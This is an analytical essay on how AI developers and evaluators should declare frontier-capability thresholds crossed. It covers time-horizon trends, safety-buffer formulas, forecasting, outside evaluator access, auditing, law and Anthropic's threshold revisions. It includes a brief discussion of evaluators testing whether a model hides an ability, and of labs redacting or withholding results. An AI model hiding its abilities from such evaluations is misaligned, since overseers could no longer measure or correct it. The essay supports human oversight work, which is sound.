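AISI's "too early to tell" applied only to what the two newest models meant. It still reported that the earlier doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. At those rates, task length grows five to eight times in a year, and a company planning its defences could prepare for at least that much growth without waiting for the open question to be settled. AISI also wrote that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold, or how the skills would work against defended systems. A lab therefore can't cite the report as clearance, nor can a critic cite it as proof that a threshold has been crossed.

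It would also help if evaluators said why they can't answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses categories that include problems on which experts have no consensus and problems where people know what to do but haven't done it. AISI's shortage of long tasks is mostly the second kind, and the institute said it was building harder tests. A reader who knows this can expect a better answer within months. But more tasks wouldn't settle a disagreement about what "meaningful help" to a novice means.

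### The case against withholding

An evaluator that decides whether to publish after seeing the results can withhold inconvenient ones, and so can the company it is testing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. The company with the worst results has the most to gain from withdrawing, and the remaining results would make the industry look safer than it is. METR also let companies redact non-public information. It explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective.

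Evaluators can reduce this problem by announcing in advance when they will abstain. For instance, an evaluator could say that it won't publish a time horizon if a model solves more than 90% of the longest tasks. It could also limit how often it abstains. Some statistical methods do this by minimising the loss from errors while keeping the share of abstentions below a set level. A percentage limit is of little use to an evaluator that tests five models a year, but such an evaluator could promise to publish a lower bound whenever it abstains.

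Withholding a judgement also leaves the decision to the lab, which has the most money at stake and least wants a false alarm. Even when the lab's case is weak, an evaluator can give its own verdict along with its objections, as METR did in its spring review of Anthropic's risk report. If one test fails, the evaluator may still have other grounds for a verdict. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for company-wide assessments that would use real-world impacts, extrapolation and information requested from the companies, as well as capability tests.

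A rough estimate may be enough for the decision. If a lab acts at 10%, an estimate of between 20% and 60% is imprecise but still gives the lab sufficient reason to act.

METR (2025) gave another argument for publishing when it explained how it had presented its trial of programmers. It wrote short summaries, although these are always somewhat inaccurate, because people who knew less about the work would otherwise have written their own, perhaps with less care. METR led with the finding that AI slowed programmers down, although it had considered leading with the finding that they overestimate how much AI helps them, which it thought was more robust. It chose the slowdown because the effect was real and measured, and because playing it down would have relied on METR's own beliefs being right.

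### Numbers that outlive their caveats

The best reply is that people remember a number long after they have forgotten its flaws. METR's paper on time horizons discussed their limits at length, but many readers still took the result to be about all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a program can score. METR later wished its blog post had been clearer, and in January 2026 it was still correcting misinterpretations in one of its *Notes*. *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025".

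Headlines also drop the caveats from hedged results. Help Net Security reported AISI's May findings as *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which is accurate about the newest models but omits the doubt about whether the pace will last. Headlines reduced METR's range for Anthropic to "twice as fast".

This is a strong reason not to publish a number on its own when it is mostly an artefact of the test, such as 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a weak reason to publish nothing. A headline writer who gets no number will find one elsewhere, and METR's 1.9 misled few people about the main point, that progress had sped up a great deal.

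An evaluator should withhold a single figure when reasonable ways of analysing the data put it on opposite sides of the cut-off, and report the range or the competing values instead. It should withhold a verdict only when it can't even say whether the lab has enough reason to act. METR expected people to share the chart from its programmer trial without the paper, so it put the most important context in the title and subtitle. Evaluators should do the same with threshold results. The sentence people will repeat could be "we cannot exclude a doubling", with the estimate of 1.9 further down.

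## How far ahead of the evidence should a threshold be declared?

By the time an evaluator publishes its results on a model, the developer is usually working on stronger ones. METR's comparison of Anthropic's pace before and after October 2025 came out in November 2026, and it still did not settle whether the pace had doubled. A company that waits for that kind of proof before starting on safeguards may start a year late.

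### Lagging and leading indicators

Benchmark scores can lag far behind changes in research speed. Suppose an index of capabilities rises 15 points a year, and individual models score up to 3 points above or below the trend. On 1 January the pace of research doubles, but new methods take three months to reach a finished model, so scores don't start rising faster until April. In July the models are less than 4 points above the old trend, which could be mostly luck. In October they are 7.5 points above it. The developer gets clear evidence nine months after the change, and outsiders, who see only released models, get it later.

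Leading indicators change earlier but are less closely tied to capabilities. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the amount of code the company's engineers ship. That amount can rise as soon as people change how they work, but it can also rise without leading to better models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10 times for today, because faster progress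 uses up the easy ideas sooner, and called the figure very uncertain.

In her model, progress keeps its new pace only if the speed-up in labour keeps growing. A lab that measured this speed-up well would therefore have some warning of both a slowdown and further acceleration. No lab can rely on that warning yet, because the best measurement so far is an informal staff poll.

### Verdicts on a model and on a direction

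A company should base its choice of release safeguards on a verdict about the finished model, because other testers can repeat the tests and challenge the result. A verdict about where the company's research is heading covers models that nobody has trained, so nobody can test it yet, but the company can use it to decide when to start preparing. Anthropic gave one verdict of each kind, a day apart, in November. It is a mistake to treat "no current model has reached the threshold" as a reason not to prepare, or "we expect to reach it" as a finding about the model already on sale.

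Google DeepMind accepts evidence about its own progress for its AI research thresholds, but not for its weapons thresholds. An attacker might work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a model's knowledge of weapons. The company doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a fair guide to what its models can contribute to that research. This approach is sensible, although a record of past progress also lags behind what the models can currently do.

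The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to take measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable. METR quotes this requirement in its survey of company policies.

### The size of the safety buffer

A safety buffer is the distance between the level of capability that triggers action and the level the developer considers dangerous. If a capability doubles every d months and the tests are t months apart, then between two tests it grows by a factor of

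2^(t / d)

If capability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, capability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A developer could test a model that scores just below the trigger today and have one 2.8 times as capable just before the next test. To keep that later model below the dangerous level, the developer has to set the trigger at no more than 1/2.8 of that level, or about 35%.

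The trigger has to be lower still if safeguards take time to build. Suppose they take b months, and the test might understate the capability by a factor of e. Then

trigger = dangerous level / (e × 2^((t + b) / d))

In the table, tests are six months apart and safeguards take three months. The figures in hours are based on the invented cut-off used earlier, which sets the dangerous level at a time horizon of 40 hours.

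| Doubling time | Trigger for the test interval alone | With time to build safeguards | If the test may also read 1.5 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% (10 h) | 12.5% (5 h) | 8% (3.3 h) |
| 4 months | 35% (14 h) | 21% (8.4 h) | 14% (5.6 h) |
| 7 months | 55% (22 h) | 41% (16 h) | 27% (11 h) |

METR's January estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 was just below the lowest trigger in the four-month row. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours.

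In the formula, cutting a month from the test interval raises the trigger as much as cutting a month from the building time. With a four-month doubling time, testing every three months would raise the trigger from 21% to 35%. Having the safeguards ready in advance would do the same, and may be easier than running a full set of tests twice as often.

A developer that uses an old doubling time will set its trigger too high. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If a developer kept the 55% trigger while the capability was doubling every four months, a model just below the trigger could have a successor at the dangerous level in about three and a half months, and one at 1.6 times that level by the next test.

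The formula applies only to measures that grow by a steady factor, as time horizons roughly do. A quiz score can't double from 80%, so a developer who relies on a quiz needs an easier test that models pass well before they become dangerous.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind took this approach in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. It also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It would choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass while still more than one such interval away from a critical level. If a model passed these tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add precautions such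 as more precise tests.

Scheduling tests by growth in effective compute, rather than by months, makes them more frequent when progress speeds up. In the example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a baseline year, so tests triggered by a sixfold increase come about every ten months. At double that pace, they come about every five. A company that tests every six months would instead see the growth between tests rise from threefold to ninefold. The drawback is that effective compute is much harder to measure than time, because someone has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved.

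In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes the buffer without those numbers. It says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. This lets the company respond to faster progress, but outsiders can't work out how large the buffer is.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro as having reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* adds Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google judged that the first three had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's cyber test, but completed none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish.

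A buffer should trigger an alert several models before the danger arrives. But once every new model triggers it, the alert no longer shows how much closer the latest one is, and Google needed the newer challenges to measure that. Even those results leave considerable uncertainty. If the 13 challenges are a fair sample of similar ones, Gemini 3 Pro's true success rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

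Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the biology alert, and Google could not at first rule out that the model was at the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it wasn't. Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach the alert, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and no worse on a virology test. Between the two assessments, Google had revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, but it meant that the alert was no longer reached, without any sign that the models had become less capable. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

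### Test intervals and estimated dates

Other companies set intervals in months, or in a mix of months and compute. According to METR's survey of December 2025, Microsoft screened its most advanced models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed for every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

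Over a six-month interval between tests, a doubling time of seven months produces growth by a factor of 1.8, and a doubling time of four months produces growth by a factor of 2.8. A company that kept the same interval and triggers as the doubling time shortened has therefore lost part of its buffer.

Developers can also estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, has a section for these estimates so that safeguards can be ready in time. For each type of risk, the developer gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier, with its assumptions and the main sources of uncertainty.

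The 10% date, by which the model has a 10% chance of reaching the tier, is usually the one to plan by. Suppose that in January a developer puts the 10% date in June and the 50% date in December, and its safeguards take six months to build. If it plans by the 50% date and starts in June, there is an even chance that the model will reach the tier before the safeguards are finished. If it starts in January, the chance is 10%. Acting becomes worthwhile at that level when a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

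### How well anyone can tell one trend from another

All these calculations need a growth rate, and the data don't settle it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a definite date. A flexible curve can match past data well and still predict badly, so the study fitted each curve to the early results, checked its predictions of later ones, then added a data point and repeated the process. It mainly compared prediction errors over the six months after each fit.

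Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

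The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

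The study doesn't confirm Anthropic's declaration either. Epoch linked the acceleration it found to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, while METR's comparison concerns a further change after October 2025. A change in training methods can also speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

But uncertainty about the curve matters less for a safety buffer than it seems to. Suppose one forecaster expects a doubling every four months indefinitely, and another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before.

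| Time ahead | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | Over 400 times |

The two forecasters would choose almost the same trigger for tests six months apart, but their forecasts for the year after next differ widely. A sudden jump threatens the buffer more than gradual acceleration does, and Epoch found such a jump when reasoning models arrived. A developer that changes its training methods should test soon afterward, even if its next scheduled test is later.

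### Objections to declaring on a forecast

Forecast errors grow quickly with distance. If the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months, a capability will grow by a factor of 1.8 to 4 in six months, and by a factor of 11 to 256 in two years. Even METR's team, which had good information, made a forecast about Anthropic that was too low, and a company that relied on such a forecast would have prepared too late. The risk of error is a strong objection to declaring a threshold met because of what might happen in 2028, but a much weaker objection to forecasting one test interval plus the time needed to build safeguards.

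An early trigger can also go off long before safeguards are needed. If the test is accurate and the doubling time is four months, a trigger at 14% of the dangerous level goes off about eleven months before a model gets there. Imposing every safeguard on users for those eleven months would be hard to justify. Google DeepMind's alerts instead start an assessment and a response plan, which is a better use of the buffer. The developer can build and test its safeguards during that time, then apply them once it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the dangerous level.

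A threshold may already contain a buffer, as Anthropic's AI research threshold does if it is the early warning that METR takes it for. Declaring such a threshold crossed because of a forecast adds a second buffer. This may still be wise if the safeguards are slow to build, but the developer should say what capability level it thinks is dangerous. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the combined buffer is too large or too small.

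#### Claims that nobody can refute

If a company declares a threshold met because it expects its models to improve, and its next model improves slowly, it can say that it meant the model after that. Anthropic could do this because it didn't specify in its declaration which models it expected to improve, by how much, or by when.

Some public forecasts are much easier to check than others. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing costs. The prediction specifies a measure and a period, so anyone can check it against METR's figures after 2027. Cotra wrote on 6 November that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. That claim has a date, but it is conditional and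 has no probability attached, so it would be hard to mark right or wrong.

A company could do better by giving a probability, such as a 70% chance that its models finished between January and June 2027 will improve at least twice as fast as its models did before October 2025. A standard way to score such a forecast is to count the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. The company would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't, while someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25 every time. One result proves little, but a company that published four such forecasts in every risk report would have 8 to 16 scores a year to compare with that 0.25.

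Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. It could still leave a dated copy with METR and let METR publish it once the models are released, when the forecasts would be much less useful to competitors.

#### Publicity and profit

An early declaration can impress investors, and Anthropic made one while preparing to sell shares. A company can also delay a declaration to avoid paying for safeguards. Scoring forecasts against later results would reveal a habit of exaggerating or understating progress, but only after several rounds.

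Publishing the formula beforehand would work sooner. If a developer has announced its test interval, its building time, its allowance for error and how it will calculate the doubling time, then a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four lowers the trigger from 41% to 21% without anyone having to decide. The developer could still skew the inputs, but it would have to do so before it knew which answer it wanted. It also helps if the developer must start expensive security work as soon as it declares a threshold met. It then has little reason to make the declaration for publicity, though it has more reason to delay, which makes the published trigger more important.

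## Who should make the declaration, and how can it be checked or withdrawn?

Publishing a trigger in advance restrains a company only if someone else can object when the company misapplies it. At present, the company that built the model also decides whether the model has reached a threshold, and outsiders have few ways to challenge that decision.

### Who decides now

At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, receive the decision and the staff's criticism afterwards. They have to approve a report only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's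 models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Employees can make these reports anonymously and can send them to an executive outside the officer's control, or to a board member if the report is about the officer. These channels protect fairly well against misconduct but do less for honest disagreement. An employee who thinks there is a 40% chance that a threshold has been crossed, when the company puts it at 10%, has not found a breach of the policy. That opinion may reach the board as feedback, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish it.

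Anthropic must give the full risk report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one term was that the board's safety committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permitted it. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body decides whether to accept any remaining risk, but the company has published less about how that body handles disagreement.

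### Verdicts that cost money and verdicts that make it

A finding that a threshold has been reached can delay a product while competitors catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

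A developer that warns about its model is also claiming that the model is powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. On the day of the November announcement, Anthropic's shares rose 7% to 10%, depending on when reporters checked. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches notes in *Same Song, New Ticker* that a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay, though they clearly didn't punish it much.

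The newsletter also found that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", listing it as a business risk. It argues that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. That danger is a good reason to trust the facts in a prospectus but a weaker reason to trust its judgements, since a company that may have crossed a threshold is safer from lawsuits if it warns too early than too late.

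These interests conflict, and nobody outside the lab can tell which was stronger in a given case. It would be wrong to assume that every lab understates its models' abilities or that every lab exaggerates them.

### What outside evaluators can see and what they can publish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

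| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal signals and substantial information | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals, including the right to train the model further, and comprehensive information | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

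Evaluators with deeper access to a model can rule out a capability more confidently. Seeing the model's probability for each possible answer tells them more per question than seeing only the chosen answer, which narrows the error bars. If they can train the model further, they can also check whether it has a hidden ability.

Under this scheme, a test that may decide whether a model has crossed a threshold belongs at AL3. Actual testing has often been far from that level. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

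METR had far more time and data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. The access levels cover the model, information about it, and time, but not the right to publish, and limits on publishing were the main constraint on METR's work. An evaluator with AL3 access and a strict confidentiality agreement may know whether the threshold has been crossed but be able to tell the public very little.

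#### Whether METR is independent enough

Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. Companies choose whether to grant this kind of access. One co-author of the November report declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the project. METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

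METR responds that it takes no money from the labs, tries to be open about the terms of its investigations, and considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time of the report, and an employee who received a job offer like that one would now have to withdraw from the project.

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still fear losing access. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026, and Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which is somewhat reassuring. But one company's tolerance over a few months is too little evidence to predict how a lab would treat an evaluator whose verdict blocked a major release.

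A reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Friendship with someone at the company doesn't disqualify a reviewer, which matters because the field is small.

#### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to check a company's claims, much as accountants check its finances. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between a lab and an auditing job. Standard terms would stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Because the audit would cover the whole company, it would suit a declaration about the company's pace of research better than a test of one model would.

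They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the upper two levels are not yet feasible. So an auditor today might confirm that a company analysed its models properly but couldn't rule out that it had hidden a stronger one.

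The proposal has its own conflict of interest, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get the work. But it also calls for a government-backed body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Under the proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a redacted one. In a case like METR's redactions, someone with authority over the company could then weigh the redacted evidence.

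### What the law requires in December 2026

European law comes closest to regulating the determination itself. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. In it, they must explain why the risks are acceptable, how they decided to go ahead, and under what foreseeable conditions their justification would no longer hold.

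Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, and ask them to withdraw a model from the market. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore challenge a finding of "not reached", although the company still sets the threshold.

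California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. For each new model, the developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessment and explain outsiders' role in it. Materially false or misleading statements about that risk can lead to a fine of up to $1 million, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

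The state laws mainly test whether a company did what it said it would do, which gives developers a reason to be vague. It is very hard to show that a developer broke a promise to use "holistic judgement", but easy to show that it ignored an exact cut-off it had published. Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each deal with the California law in a separate compliance framework. A law that required a numerical cut-off, or at least a published probability, would remove some of the advantage of being vague.

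### Amodei's proposal for an agency

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Under such a law, companies would no longer make the final decision about their own thresholds.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a proposed law would require tests run by government agencies or licensed third parties. It would also allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait.

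Anthropic had argued since June for a regulator that could act on test results. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for official power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, that set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophe. These figures specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so an agency would still have to choose a probability at which to act.

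The strongest reason for an agency is that it could require every company to do the same calculation. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI later published its own result on a similar measure and, according to Mother Jones, found only a small increase. An agency with both sets of data could find out whether the results differ because of the companies' models or their methods.

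#### Objections from both sides

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow the United States down and could let China catch up. Amodei responds by proposing tighter export controls on chips, which he thinks would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful.

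Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also starts from competition with China but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic agency cannot manage it without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

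Lifland's objection is serious, but it is more about how long a slowdown must last than about who should judge a threshold. An international agreement would also need someone to determine when a country had crossed an agreed line, and a national agency would have practice at this. The more practical worry is that a regulator would update its thresholds too slowly. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice between February and July, and a regulator that needed a year to do the same would be enforcing a threshold that no longer matched the danger.

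It would be sensible for the company to make the first determination, because it has the data and can apply safeguards the same day. An outside evaluator with full access would publish a separate verdict. The agency would settle any disagreement, and the stricter verdict would apply until it did. Congress may take this up in 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may resist.

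### When a declaration may be withdrawn

A correct finding that a particular model has reached a threshold stays correct, because the model's weights don't change and better tools can only bring out more of its ability. The developer should therefore withdraw the finding only if it learns that the original evidence was wrong or gets much better evidence against the finding.

A finding about a company's pace of research can stop being true, because research can speed up one year and slow down the next. If it slows, the company can say that it met the threshold in November but no longer does, without admitting an error. If the company based its declaration on a forecast, as Anthropic did, it should withdraw the declaration if the forecast hasn't come true by a date it set when declaring.

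One reassuring result is often not enough to justify removing safeguards. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model has crossed the threshold at 60% and keeps safeguards in place whenever that chance is above 10%. The model then fails a new test that 90% of models with the ability and 20% of models without it pass. A model with the ability is one-eighth as likely to fail as a model without it (10% against 80%), so the odds of a crossing fall from 1.5 to about 0.19 and the probability to 16%. The model probably lacks the ability, but the safeguards should stay because 16% is still above 10%. If the model also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability falls to about 2% and the developer can remove the safeguards.

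Verdicts of "not reached" should also be able to lapse. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. If a verdict assumed that no outside team could raise the model's score by more than 10 points, and a team raises it by 25, the verdict should lapse that day, without waiting for a committee to meet.

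A competitor's release is no reason to withdraw a declaration, because it doesn't change what the developer's own model can do. It may, however, change what the safeguards can achieve.

### Corrected thresholds and relaxed ones

A company can also reword a threshold to avoid declaring it crossed. Anthropic records its revisions in a public changelog, so anyone can compare the revision dates with later decisions.

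| In force | What changed | Anthropic's reason | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | For biology, the danger came mostly from many users getting past the safeguards | Claude Opus 4, released under ASL-3 eight days later |
| 26 May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | To track the danger better | Claude Mythos 5, judged below the threshold two weeks later |
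| 8 July 2026 | AI research that only keeps overall progress steady does not count as a crossing | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement | A report on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, which found the threshold not met |

People discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it, which is also when they are most tempted to change it for the wrong reasons. So although the timing looks bad, we can't tell from the dates alone whether a revision was a correction.

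Judging the model under both the old and new wordings of the threshold would help far more. If the result is the same, the revision did no harm. If the model reaches the threshold only under the old wording, the company should apply the old wording to that model.

Anthropic's stated reason for the July change is that if AI's growing contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace without running away. This is a reasonable correction, but it gives up some warning. Suppose AI doubles a lab's pace while other sources of progress fall by half, so the overall pace stays at its original level. If AI's multiplier then rises to 3 and the other sources stop falling, the pace jumps to 1.5 times that level, and the revised wording provides no warning beforehand.

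Companies should also describe a revision the same way everywhere. When Anthropic redefined the AI research threshold in April 2026, it said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but said that the new threshold definition involved "some substantive changes".

#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

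The February 2026 rewrite changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped the promise because, in its view, the total danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

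Anthropic openly called this relaxation a change. The argument that a pause by one company may achieve little when its rivals are close behind makes an unconditional promise to pause look unwise, but it doesn't justify the new default. Under the old policy, a company had to stop if it lacked evidence of safety. The new policy requires a delay only when there is clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every rival at that level can show its risks are contained. Such evidence is rare, so uncertainty now usually means going ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on the old promise and will trust the next one less, which is hard to answer.

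Anthropic has also said that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and in November it delayed a training run. That counts in its favour, but as Tech Trenches points out, outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. The embedded evaluators could publicly confirm both dates if Anthropic let them.

### What a declaration should contain

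Others can check a declaration if it has the parts in this example, a fictional company's declaration about its pace of research. The probabilities, votes and dates are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | Progress at twice the historical rate, under the policy in force since July. We compare with our best earlier period, not with an estimate of this year without AI. |
| Evidence for | Our models' index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). |
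| Evidence against | The figure is 1.4 when we include other companies' models. |
| Probability | 45% that the rate has already doubled, and 75% that it will have by June. Because we expect a doubling, we declare the threshold met. |
| Dissent | Two of nine reviewers put the second figure below 30%. Their reasons are attached in their own words. |
| Consequences | We log all research from today. The next large training run waits until an outside team has tested our security. |
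| Review | 1 July, or sooner if we finish a new model. We will withdraw the declaration if the rate for January to June is below 1.5 under the same method. |

The first row would have prevented much of the argument over Anthropic's threshold, which was about the choice of baseline. The dissenters should write the dissent themselves, because a summary by the people who outvoted them will tend to understate the disagreement. Names are unnecessary, and anonymity would probably make the answers more honest.

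Very little in such a table would help a competitor train a model, and the company could hold back a sensitive forecast until the review. An evaluator with access to the company could sign the table to confirm that its figures match the internal ones and that it includes every dissent.
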